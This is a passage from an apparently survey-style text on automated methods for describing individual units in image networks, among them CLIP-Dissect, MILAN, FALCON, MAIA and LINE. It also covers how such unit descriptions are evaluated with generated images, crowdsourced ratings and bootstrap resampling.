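For simplicity, this example gives each unit's two strongest images a weight of 1 and the others 0. For unit A, the fit is 0.38 × 0.50 = 0.19 for "lamp" and 0.62 × 0.50 = 0.31 for "room", so "room" fits better. But "room" fits unit B even better, at 0.88 × 0.62 = 0.55, while "lamp" fits it at only 0.05. Averaged over the two units, the fit is 0.12 for "lamp" and 0.43 for "room". Unit A's similarity is therefore log(0.19/0.12) ≈ 0.5 for "lamp" and log(0.31/0.43) ≈ −0.3 for "room", so its label is "lamp".

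The probabilities for an image must add up to 1 over the list, so each word gets 0.50 for the beach even though neither fits it. A unit that responded only to beaches would still get one of the two labels.

### How far the word list reaches

CLIP-Dissect labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes on one graphics processor, while network dissection took more than four hours. It was also more accurate on the final layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. Among the 267 units whose class names appear in Broden, CLIP-Dissect named 58% correctly and network dissection 44%, with both methods using Broden's images and words. Final-layer units are an easy test because each one learned to match a single named class. Oikarinen and Weng also checked CLIP-Dissect's descriptions of 500 randomly chosen units and judged 65.5% of them a good match.

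The vocabulary is much larger than Broden's, but it is still a list. Oikarinen and Weng measured how similar in meaning the labels of final-layer units were to the true class names, with 1 as the maximum score. The average was 0.42 with 3,000 words, 0.53 with 20,000, and 0.97 when the list was the class names. A list of single words also has no entry for "the corner of a room", the MIT group's example of a concept missing from Broden. A user can add such a phrase without drawing masks, but has to think of it first.

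The method can label a unit correctly even when the image set doesn't contain the concept. Oikarinen and Weng repeated the test on the ImageNet ResNet-50 with images from CIFAR-100, which has no dogs or birds. Accuracy over all 1,000 classes fell from 95.0% to 46.2%, but the method still found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It identified two heron units from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. Network dissection could not do this, because the IoU for a concept that never appears is zero. However, a correct label can rest on faint resemblances that both CLIP and the tested network respond to.

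Oikarinen and Weng consider the loss of location the method's main limitation. The method averages a unit's activations over all positions. On a 7 by 7 grid, an activation of 10 at one position and 0 elsewhere averages about 0.2, so the method treats it like a weak activation of 0.2 everywhere. CLIP also scores the image as a whole. This makes simple local patterns harder to name, although the method did identify several units for colours and one for text.

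### Training a captioner on people's descriptions

MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), by Hernandez and colleagues, generates a phrase to describe each unit instead of choosing a concept from a fixed list. It represents each unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with masks that show where the unit's activation exceeds its own 99th percentile.

Ordinary caption datasets describe one whole scene at a time, so Hernandez and colleagues collected a new dataset. They showed people the masked images for about 20,000 units and asked what the visible regions had in common. Three people described each unit, which gave 60,000 descriptions. The units came from seven networks, including AlexNets, ResNets, image generators and a vision transformer.

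From these data they trained two models. One estimates *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person would describe the regions *E* with the phrase *d*. The other estimates *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would use the phrase for any unit at all. In principle, MILAN then looks for the phrase with the highest pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{pmi}(d;E)=\log p(d\mid E)-\log p(d)$$

The second term penalises phrases that fit many units. Without a weight, it also penalises common words such as "the" and produces clumsy phrases. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply it by λ = 0.2, take 50 phrases to which the first model assigns high probability, and rank them by the weighted score.

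Suppose a unit responds to grass near animals, but not to grass alone. The first model might give "animals" a probability of 2% and "grass near animals" 1%. An ordinary captioner would choose "animals". If people use "animals" for 1% of all units and "grass near animals" for 0.01%, the weighted scores are

$$\log 0.02-0.2\log 0.01\approx-2.99\qquad\text{and}\qquad \log 0.01-0.2\log 0.0001\approx-2.76$$

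The more specific phrase now ranks first. With λ = 0.2, a phrase that is 100 times rarer overall than another can be up to 2.5 times less likely for this unit and still rank above it (100<sup>0.2</sup> ≈ 2.5).

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN on four networks that they left out of its training. They compared its phrases with human descriptions using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, the captioner without the second term 0.27 to 0.34, and network dissection 0.21 to 0.25. The comparison with network dissection is biased towards MILAN, because MILAN learned to write in the style of the dataset that the human descriptions come from, whereas network dissection gives only a concept name. The comparison with the captioner is fairer, and MILAN's gain over it ranged from 0.01 to 0.08.

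The score also depended on how closely the new network resembled those in the training data. It was 0.47 for new units from an AlexNet whose other units were in the training data, but 0.28 for a ResNet when the training data came only from AlexNets. MILAN also made mistakes on unfamiliar concepts, such as calling brass instruments noodle dishes. Some descriptions were too vague to be useful ("similar color patterns"), and others referred to the surroundings instead of the marked region.

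### Discarding words that also fit weak images

A word may describe all of a unit's top images without naming what activates the unit. Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) addressed this in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* with FALCON, which compares images that strongly activate the unit with similar images that activate it only weakly. They mostly studied the last layer, where each unit outputs one number per image.

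FALCON first crops the top images to the parts that matter most for the unit, which it finds from the gradient of the unit's activation. CLIP then finds the five best-fitting captions for each crop in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. The method splits the captions into words and short phrases and scores each word *w* by

$$\text{score}(w)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{q\in T}\max_{p}\,C^{w}_{q,p}$$

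where *T* is the set of top images and *C<sup>w</sup><sub>q,p</sub>* is CLIP's score for caption *p* and image *q* if the caption contains *w*, and 0 if it doesn't.

For the comparison, FALCON looks for images that activate all the other units much as the top images do, but activate this one less than average. It then discards any word that also describes these images. One unit responded to komondors, large dogs with a corded white coat. Its highest-scoring words were "white" (0.37) and "dog" (0.30), but other white dogs did not activate the unit, so FALCON dropped both and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". The remaining words describe what distinguishes the unit, though a reader who doesn't know the breed may not realise it responds to dogs.

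FALCON's top five concepts had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.84 when people judged their relevance on Mechanical Turk. These figures cover only units that FALCON can describe. Kalibhat and colleagues report that studying units singly explains less than 20% of a network's final layer, while studying them in pairs or groups explains much more. One unit, for example, responded to both mushrooms and water towers.

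The 20% figure depends heavily on the selection rule. A unit counts as explainable only if more than ten images activate it above a high threshold, which Kalibhat and colleagues set by inspection for each network. A lower threshold would admit more units, but their images would probably be more mixed. Because the figure measures how many units respond very strongly to enough images for this method, we can't compare it with the share of units that score above 0.04 on Broden.

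### Testing descriptions on new images

The methods described so far all use a given set of images. If every lamp in the set stands on a table, these methods cannot show whether a unit responds to lamps or to tables with lamps on them. With image generators, researchers can test a description on pictures made for that purpose.

Describe-and-Dissect, which Bai, Iyer and colleagues present in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), adds such a test as its last step. The method first adds crops to the image set so that local patterns fill more of a picture. A captioning model describes the images that activate the unit most, and a language model condenses the captions into a few candidate phrases. An image generator then draws pictures for each candidate, and the phrase whose pictures activate the unit best becomes the description. The method needs no training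 of its own, but the test can only choose among these candidates, so it can't recover a concept missing from the captions.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) presents MAIA, a system that can revise and retest its hypothesis about what a unit detects. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, to write short Python programs that run experiments on the unit and return the activations and masked images. These programs can retrieve the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the unit most, generate pictures from text, or edit existing pictures. For example, MAIA can compare the unit's response to a bow tie on a pet and on a child, or add antelope horns to a horse. After each experiment, it refines its hypothesis or stops and gives a description and a short label.

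Rott Shaham and colleagues tested MAIA on 100 units from each of three networks: a ResNet-152, a vision transformer trained with DINO, and CLIP's image network. For each description, they generated images that should activate the unit if the description was accurate, and others that should not. MAIA's descriptions predicted the activations better than MILAN's in all three networks. They often did as well as descriptions by human experts, who used the same tools on a quarter of the units.

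An agent can also run poor experiments. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA still needs human guidance to avoid confirmation bias and drawing conclusions from too few images. To reduce the bias, they let MAIA pass images to a second copy of GPT-4V that is not shown the earlier experiments. Small samples remain a concern in later uses such as *AnyBottle* (2026), which runs a version of MAIA on smaller local models and instructs them to prefer experiments of one to three prompts or edits and to conclude after 25 rounds. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) builds on MAIA's tools, can use newer models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and can reuse results from one program in the next.

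### A simpler loop

The method in *LINE*, first released in April 2026, keeps the repeated testing but gives the language model much less freedom. For each unit, it maintains a scoreboard of concepts. It starts from the 1,000 ImageNet class names, measures how strongly 50 photographs of each class activate the unit, and puts the best five on the scoreboard along with five random ones. Then it repeats four steps, usually ten times:

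1. A language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words.
2. An image generator draws five pictures of it, with different angles and lighting.
3. The pictures go through the network under study.
4. The unit's average activation becomes the concept's score and goes on the scoreboard.

If *A<sub>t</sub>* is the set of activations for concept *t*, the score is simply

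$$s_t=\frac{1}{|A_t|}\sum_{a\in A_t}a$$

At the end, the language model proposes a more general concept based on the top three, and the highest-scoring concept becomes the label. One unit's scoreboard began with "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the loop later produced "weightlifting". The final general concept, "table-based exercise", scored lower but may describe the mixture of images better.

On average, the language model supplied the winning label for 25% of units, and for up to 44% in some cases. The other winning labels were ImageNet class names, so for most units the search found nothing better than an existing class name. The language model's share is a useful measure of what an open vocabulary adds, at least in the deep layers of these networks. However, the search can fail when a unit matches none of the starting names. In one test it never found "graduation attire", apparently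 because the initial labels offered no clue.

*LINE* compares the methods on *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark that generates images from each description and tests whether they activate the unit more than ordinary photographs do. The table gives the AUC for 100 units per network.

| Network | Trained on | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
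| ResNet-18 | Places365 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

LINE also came first on two vision transformers, but a bug in Describe-and-Dissect's code makes its scores there unreliable. The benchmark favours LINE, because both use the same image generator, and LINE searches for descriptions whose generated images activate the unit. With a different generator, LINE's score fell but stayed above those of the other methods. On a measure that uses no generated images, LINE came first overall, but Describe-and-Dissect did better on both Places365 networks.

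*LINE* attributes the low scores of Describe-and-Dissect to cropping. A crop may contain only an unrecognisable fragment, and the captioner then produces vague phrases such as "various perched creatures". This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of cropping because the two methods differ in many other ways.

The repeated tests take a lot of computing time, 88% of which goes to generating images. Each unit requires 105 images, five for each of ten starting concepts, ten proposals and a summary. For the 2,048 units in the last layer of a ResNet-50, that is about 215,000 images, unless units share them.

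The search is also biased towards extremes because it selects the concept with the highest average activation, even if the unit responds to many other things almost as strongly. When a unit responds to several unrelated themes, the loop may explore only one. The scoreboard keeps the other concepts tested, so a reader can check whether a very different one scored almost as high.

### Masks without human annotators

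The 2017 method compared regions of the image, but most of its successors stopped doing so. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, November 2025) compares regions again, using an open-vocabulary segmentation model. The user supplies images and a list of concepts of their choice, and the model masks the pixels that belong to each one, including concepts that were not outlined in its training data.

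The descriptions are logical formulas, which Mu and Andreas introduced in 2020 for Broden's concepts. A formula combines up to three concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT. For example, "(cat AND white) OR dog" covers the pixels of white cats and of all dogs. The method searches for the formula whose pixels have the highest IoU with the unit's active region. La Rosa and Gilpin divide each unit's activations into five ranges, from lowest to highest, and search for a separate formula for each range instead of describing only the top activations.

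To find out what is lost when automatic masks replace human ones, they compared three sources of masks for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365: ADE20K's human outlines, a segmentation model with a fixed vocabulary, and the open-vocabulary model. The table gives the average IoU for four of the five ranges. The last column shows how much the concepts in the formulas based on human masks overlap with those in the formulas based on open-vocabulary masks.

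| Activation range | Human masks | Fixed vocabulary | Open vocabulary | Shared concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 | 86% |
| Second | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 91% |
| Fourth | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 70% |
| Highest | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 56% |

The average IoU is similar for all three, and La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that automatic masks cause no significant loss of quality. However, the last column shows that 44% of the concepts differ in the highest range, which is the closest to what network dissection measures. Some differences are trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player" for the same unit. Others are errors by the segmentation model, which often marked upright tanks as arcade machines. As in the 2020 version of network dissection, a high IoU doesn't rule out such errors.

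The open-vocabulary method is most useful where no human masks exist. La Rosa and Gilpin applied it to a ResNet-50 trained to recognise bird species. When the search used human masks from ADE20K's scenes, it produced labels unrelated to birds, such as "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328. With bird photographs and concepts for species, colours and body parts, the open-vocabulary method gave labels suited to the task. In a study with 100 participants, people rated the relevance of these labels at 4.30 out of 5, compared with 1.51 for the labels from ADE20K and 2.59 for the fixed vocabulary. The fixed vocabulary scored higher on whether the concept appeared in the active regions, at 3.83 against 3.32, but it often gave the label "bird", which is rarely wrong for a picture of a bird.

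Users can also add concepts after looking at a unit. When La Rosa and Gilpin added terms for shops and shop windows, one unit's formula changed to include them and its IoU rose. Such an increase is weak evidence on its own, since searching a longer list tends to find a better match. Testing the new formula on images the user hasn't seen would be more convincing.

### What each method uses

The table compares the designs. "Location" means that the method uses where in the image a unit is active.

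| Method | What it needs | Location | Activations it examines | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network dissection (2017) | images with human masks | yes | top 0.5% of positions | one concept from a list, with an IoU |
| CLIP-Dissect | images, word list, CLIP | no | top 100 images | one word or phrase from a list |
| MILAN | images, captioner trained on 60,000 human descriptions | yes | top 15 images | a free phrase |
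| FALCON | images, captions, CLIP | through crops | images above a high threshold, plus similar weak ones | several words |
| Describe-and-Dissect | images, captioner, language model, image generator | through crops | top images, then generated ones | a free phrase |
| MAIA | images, language model with vision, image generator and editor | yes | usually the top 15 images first, then any it makes | a free description and a short label |
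| LINE | labelled images to start with, language model, image generator | no | average over generated images | a short free phrase and a scoreboard |
| Open-vocabulary masks | images, concept list, segmentation model | yes | five ranges, from lowest to highest | a formula with up to three concepts, with an IoU |

Methods that don't use location can also describe units that have no activation map, such as those in fully connected layers.

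### Gains and losses compared with Broden

With the larger vocabulary, Hernandez and colleagues found units that respond to human faces in networks trained on photographs with the faces blurred. They also made a classifier more robust by removing units that responded to written text, which had become a misleading clue to the class. Because the labels are ordinary text, researchers can also compare their meanings. In the final layer of a ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng found that units with larger weights to a class tended to have labels closer in meaning to the class name. The correlation was only 0.12 over all two million weights, but 0.26 for the largest 50,000.

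By dropping the fixed concept list, researchers lost a score with the same meaning in every network. An IoU of 0.1 for "lamp" is measured against the same lamps in Broden, whichever network the unit comes from. SoftWPMI, however, depends on the word list and on the other units in the layer. In the example with two units, removing unit B would reduce unit A's similarity for "lamp" from about 0.5 to 0, even though unit A and the images would be unchanged. LINE's score depends on the scale of the unit's activations. Doubling a unit's output and halving the weights that receive it would double every concept's score for that unit without changing a ReLU network's predictions.

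These scores work well for ranking one unit's labels, but a cut-off such as 0.04 would mean something different in each layer. Researchers therefore can't use them to count unique detectors and compare networks as the MIT group did. Open-vocabulary masks let researchers calculate IoU again, but they can compare the results only between networks tested with the same images, concepts, segmentation model and activation ranges.

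Pixel-level evidence helps distinguish concepts that usually appear together. Suppose a unit is active on railway tracks, and most of its top images also show a train. CLIP will score "train" highly for those images, so CLIP-Dissect may label the unit "train". With Broden's masks, the IoU for "train" would be low because the active region lies below the train. MILAN and MAIA also use the position of the active region, so they could avoid this mistake. But unlike network dissection, neither measures how much of the concept's area the unit misses across a whole dataset.

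Errors in other models can also make the new labels wrong. CLIP, like the segmentation network of 2020, may share a misleading association with the network under study, such as skis with snow, and so confirm a wrong label. This risk is greatest when researchers use CLIP to describe CLIP's own units. Broden's human annotators made mistakes too, but those were unrelated to how neural networks process images. Errors can also accumulate when a method combines several models. If a captioner, a language model and an image generator each handled 90% of units correctly, and their errors were independent, all three would succeed for only 73% of units.

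Researchers could recover some of what they lost by checking selected labels against hand-drawn masks, as in network dissection. If an open-vocabulary method proposed "splashes of water", people could outline splashes in a few hundred photographs, including many that don't activate the unit, and compute the IoU. They would need masks only for the concepts that matter to their question, and the check would not depend on the model that proposed the label.

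## How unit descriptions are evaluated

Broden lets an evaluator check the label "lamp" by comparing a unit's active region with outlines that people drew in advance. No such outlines exist for "graduation attire" or "grass near animals", so the evaluator first has to decide which images fit the phrase, and there may be many. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that having three people check every image in a test set would cost about 600 dollars for one description of one unit.

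Several free-text descriptions could also be right for the same unit, such as "hen", "chicken" and "farm bird". Comparing them with a human-written phrase shows only whether the wording agrees, so researchers have looked for ways to compare a description with the unit's activity. Some generate pictures from the description, some have a vision-language model judge existing photographs against it, and some pay people to judge a sample of those photographs.

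### Generating images from the description

In the *CoSy* benchmark, a text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL, generates 50 pictures from the description. The network then processes these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs, and the benchmark averages the unit's activation map to get one number per image. If the description is good, the generated pictures should activate the unit more than the photographs do.

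The main score is the AUC. Let *a<sub>i</sub>* be the unit's activations for *n* control images and *b<sub>j</sub>* its activations for *m* generated images. Then

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbf 1[a_i<b_j]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the generated image wins the comparison and 0 if it doesn't. For example, suppose three generated pictures of lamps give activations of 5, 4 and 1, and four control images give 3, 2, 0.5 and 0. The first two lamps each beat all four control images, and the third beats two. The AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. A second score, the mean activation difference (MAD), subtracts the control images' average activation from that of the generated images and divides the result by the standard deviation of the control activations.

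The benchmark's designers checked the procedure on output units, whose correct description is the name of their class. In four ImageNet networks, the correct name gave an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and a random class name gave 0.44 to 0.49. Generated pictures of a class activated its output unit about as strongly as real photographs. But class names such as "coffee mug" are concrete and easy to draw, so these checks don't show how well the procedure works for vaguer phrases.

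The table gives the average AUC for 50 units near the end of each network. The INVERT method chooses the dataset label for which a unit has the highest AUC.

| Network | Training | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Vision transformer | DINO | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
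| DenseNet-161 | Places365 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50 | Places365 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

INVERT and CLIP-Dissect score well above MILAN, but many of the differences between INVERT and CLIP-Dissect are too small to matter with 50 units. INVERT also has an advantage because it maximises the same quantity that the benchmark measures, as *CoSy* acknowledges. INVERT and *CoSy* share three authors. The benchmark tested FALCON only in a comparison across the layers of a ResNet-18, where it scored poorly, and all the methods did worse in earlier layers. The benchmark did not score network dissection.

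MILAN's low scores are hard to interpret because its descriptions included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing", which an image generator can hardly draw. "White areas" could be exactly right for a unit and still get a low AUC if the generated pictures show something else.

The ranking also depends on the word lists. In the original comparison, which added class names to the methods' default lists, INVERT led or tied on all four convolutional networks. When *LINE* repeated the benchmark with only the default lists, CLIP-Dissect scored higher than INVERT on three of four convolutional networks, although the two studies did not test exactly the same networks and units.

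### Whether a score reacts to a wrong label

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested the scores used to evaluate unit descriptions. They observed that almost every published test compares two lists. The first gives the unit's activation for each image, and the second records whether each image fits the description. Network dissection makes the same comparison with pixels instead of whole images. The tests differ in where the second list comes from and in the formula that compares the lists. The researchers expressed 18 scores in this form, covering the tests in 19 studies.

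They illustrate the problem with six images (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that responds only to pets.

| Description | Active images that fit the description | Fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

For a unit that activates on all images of pets and no others, the share of active images that fit the description is the same for "pet" and "animal", so this measure doesn't penalize descriptions that are too broad. The share of fitting images that activate the unit doesn't penalize descriptions that are too narrow, such as "cat". Of the three measures, only the IoU is higher for "pet" than for both alternatives.

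Papers name these two shares differently. Oikarinen and colleagues call the first one recall and the second precision, because they treat the description as a prediction of the unit's activity. Their recall is therefore what the 2014 labelling study calls precision. Yan and colleagues, who include the same three researchers, use the names the other way round.

The researchers turned this example into two general tests. The missing-labels test randomly removes half of the labels from a unit's correct concept, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds labels to random images until the concept has twice as many, as if the description were too broad. Both changes make the concept a worse match for the unit, so a useful score should fall. All scores were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a drop of more than 0.001 counted as a fall.

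The table shows how often some of the scores fell, averaged over real units from vision and language models. A score passed if, in both tests, it fell for more than 90% of real units and more than 90% of simulated units that matched their concepts perfectly.

| Score | Where the report has met it | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active images that fit | human ratings of top images | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
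| Share of fitting images that activate the unit | hit rate | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| Balanced accuracy of the unit as a classifier | the airplane unit | 64.2% | 99.5% | no |
| AUC of the unit as a classifier | CoSy, INVERT | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| MAD | CoSy | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| IoU | network dissection | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation | LINE's second test | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |

The F1 score, cosine similarity and the area under the precision–recall curve also passed. Two others gave inconclusive results, and the rest failed. Replacing the random extra labels with real broader categories, such as "animal" for "dog", gave almost the same results.

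Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose 100 of 100,000 images show a concept and a unit activates for exactly those 100. Removing half of the concept's labels lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5. The AUC stays above 0.999 and balanced accuracy hardly changes, because only 50 of the 99,950 images now counted as lacking the concept activate the unit. If the concept appeared in 20% of the images, the AUC and balanced accuracy would fall noticeably.

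This is a serious problem for benchmarks that use generated images. Each generated image is labeled with what it is meant to show, but the control photographs have no labels, and some of them may fit the description too. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks can use only scores that fail the missing-labels test. A unit that responds to all dogs could get nearly the same AUC for "dalmatian" as for "dog". A high CoSy score therefore shows that the unit responds to what the description names, but the unit may also respond to many other things.

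### What the checks mean for IoU

The result supports using IoU in network dissection, since the score penalises both kinds of error. It does not justify the cut-off of 0.04, because the tests check whether the score falls when a correct label gets worse, not how high the score must be before the label can be trusted. The researchers describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient.

A second experiment used units whose correct concept was known, mostly output units, and scored every combination of unit and concept. It then measured how consistently the correct combinations ranked above the wrong ones, with 1 as a perfect result. Correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, the area under the precision–recall curve 0.84 and IoU 0.81. The share of images with the concept that activate the unit averaged 0.80, although this measure had failed the missing-labels test.

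Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that IoU does worse than correlation because it reduces each activation to "active" or "inactive", and no single threshold suits every unit. The same problem arose with the unit whose label changed from "horse" to "brown" at a looser threshold. Correlation uses the full range of activations, so it needs no threshold. Cosine similarity doesn't need one either, but the researchers warn that it is very sensitive to a unit's average activation.

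### Rating images from the whole range

In most human studies, including the 2017 comparison, people see only the images that activate a unit most. Their ratings measure the share of activating images that fit the description. This share never fell in the extra-labels test. Raters could approve "animal" for a unit that responds only to dogs, because every image they see shows an animal.

The crowdsourced study estimated the correlation between a unit's activations and the presence of the described concept across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Rating a small random sample would not work for rare concepts. If one image in 1,000 shows the concept, a random sample of 90 images has a 91% chance of containing no examples.

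Oikarinen and colleagues solved this with importance sampling, which draws informative images more often and then gives each of them less weight. Write *ã<sub>i</sub>* for the unit's activation on image *i* and *c̃<sub>i</sub>* for the concept label, both rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of drawing image *i* and *N* is the number of images, the estimate from a sample *S* is

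$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1/N}{q_i}\,\tilde a_i\,\tilde c_i$$

An image that is 40 times as likely to be drawn as under random sampling counts for a fortieth as much. Ideally, *q<sub>i</sub>* is proportional to the size of the product *ã<sub>i</sub>c̃<sub>i</sub>*, but the labels are unknown until people rate the images, so the researchers used guesses from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP that estimates whether a text fits an image. This method needed about one-thirtieth as many ratings as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

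Rater error was the other obstacle. In a trial with five units that had clear concepts, workers gave the wrong answer 13% of the time. At that rate, if one person rated all 50,000 images for a concept that appears in 50 of them, we would expect about 44 correct detections and almost 6,500 false ones.

The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings. Let π be the probability that an image shows the concept before anyone rates it, and let η be the error rate. If *y* of *m* raters say yes, the probability becomes

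$$P=\frac{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}}{\pi(1-\eta)^{y}\eta^{m-y}+(1-\pi)\,\eta^{y}(1-\eta)^{m-y}}$$

With π = 0.01 and η = 0.13, two yes votes raise the probability to only 31%. With π = 0.5, they raise it to 98%. The study calculated its results once with π = 0.01 for every image and once with SigLIP's estimate as π. Using SigLIP's estimate cut the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. The fixed 0.01 seems low for a sample that deliberately favours images likely to contain the concept.

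The main study covered 100 units from the last block of a ResNet-50 and 100 from the last layer of a vision transformer. Two workers rated 90 images for each description, at a cost of $720 per 1,000 descriptions. The table shows the average correlations.

| Method | ResNet-50, π = 0.01 | ResNet-50, π from SigLIP | Transformer, π = 0.01 | Transformer, π from SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.178 | 0.211 | 0.151 | 0.238 |
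| CLIP-Dissect | 0.150 | 0.182 | 0.123 | 0.186 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.158 | 0.166 | 0.067 | 0.090 |
| MAIA | 0.122 | 0.131 | 0.094 | 0.152 |
| INVERT | 0.126 | 0.164 | 0.077 | 0.121 |

Linear Explanations, which ranked first throughout, describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. For this comparison, the researchers limited it to one concept per unit. They attribute its success to fitting the whole range of activations, whereas most of the other methods rely mainly on the images that activate the unit most. INVERT also uses every image, though only the order of the activations, so this difference can't fully explain the result.

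Linear Explanations has four first places, but its lead is somewhat uncertain. With π = 0.01, it is 0.02 to 0.03 ahead of the runner-up on each network, and the averages have standard errors of 0.011 to 0.018. Its lead is larger with SigLIP's estimates, but this version of Linear Explanations also uses SigLIP to choose its labels. Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect all come from the same laboratory as the study. All the correlations are also low, although rating errors probably reduce them. A correlation of 0.24 accounts for about 6% of the variation in a unit's activations.

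Network dissection did not advance to the human study. In an automatic screening that used SigLIP in place of the raters, it ranked seventh of eight methods on both networks, ahead of MILAN. Its average correlation on the ResNet-50 was 0.124, compared with 0.190 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.241 for Linear Explanations. Oikarinen and colleagues think it scored low because Broden lacks the animal species that late units in ImageNet networks respond to. They think it might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on Places. Its score of 0.034 on the transformer is not a fair test because the units there had no activation maps, so the researchers had to give it the same value at every position.

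### Resampling the images

A description can also depend on which images the researchers use. Yan and colleagues measured this with the bootstrap, a standard way of estimating how much a result varies between samples. They drew 100 new image sets from Broden, each as large as the original. The same image could appear several times in a set, and each set would leave out about 37% of the images on average. They relabelled the units with each set, using both network dissection and CLIP-Dissect with Broden's concepts.

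| Network | Method | Runs that gave the most common label | Labels needed to cover 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | network dissection | 79.2% | 2.08 |
| ResNet-50 | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 3.11 |
| Vision transformer | network dissection | 91.3% | 1.34 |
| Vision transformer | CLIP-Dissect | 51.2% | 5.93 |
| ConvNeXt | network dissection | 27.8% | 6.99 |
| ConvNeXt | CLIP-Dissect | 53.7% | 5.61 |

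On the ResNet-50, network dissection gave a unit its most common label in about four runs out of five. Yan and colleagues suggest that it was more stable than CLIP-Dissect because it uses the location of the activity. But CLIP-Dissect was more stable on ConvNeXt, even though network dissection uses location there too. This may be because ConvNeXt has far fewer concept detectors, as Godfrey and colleagues found. If a unit overlaps only slightly with many concepts, a small change in the images can change which concept overlaps most.

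Results for rare concepts should be especially unstable. A Broden label with only ten images will typically appear between 7 and 13 times in a resampled set, so its IoU may change considerably. However, stability does not prove accuracy, since a method that labelled every unit "animal" would be perfectly stable.

The paper also proves two guarantees. The first limits how far a score measured on a sample can be from its true value over all images of the same kind. It assumes a finite list of concepts and images drawn independently from the population of interest. For IoU, let *m* be the number of sampled cases in which the unit is active or the concept is present. With |*C*| concepts on the list, the error for every concept is at most

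$$r=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|C|/\delta)}{2m}}$$

with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The true score of the chosen concept is then at most 2*r* below that of the best concept on the list.

With Broden's 1,197 concepts, a 95% guarantee and *m* = 1,000, *r* is about 0.073, which is larger than the cut-off of 0.04. Reducing *r* to 0.01 would take almost 54,000 cases. Network dissection uses far more pixels than that, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph are not independent, so they can't each count as a separate case. The formula covers the worst case, and actual errors will often be much smaller, but it is still a reason for caution about small differences in IoU.

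The second guarantee covers a set of labels rather than one. Yan and colleagues collect a unit's most frequent labels until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs, then derive a minimum probability that this set contains the right concept. In the proof, they assume that the right concept is on the list and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by a fixed margin. Either assumption may not hold for Broden, because its list has gaps and many overlapping labels. They also treat the runs as independent trials, but every run resamples the same images, so if those images are unrepresentative, all 100 runs will be affected.

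Fast convergence isn't a reason to prefer a score. In the paper's simulations, plain accuracy needed the fewest images to settle near its true value, but it failed both the missing-labels and the extra-labels test. For a rare concept, accuracy is close to 100% whether or not the description is right, because most images neither show the concept nor activate the unit.

### Where the tests disagree

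*LINE* (2026) tested the same descriptions with both CoSy's AUC and the correlation with SigLIP's output for each photograph. The scores are averages over six networks.

| Method | CoSy AUC | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.76 | 0.041 |

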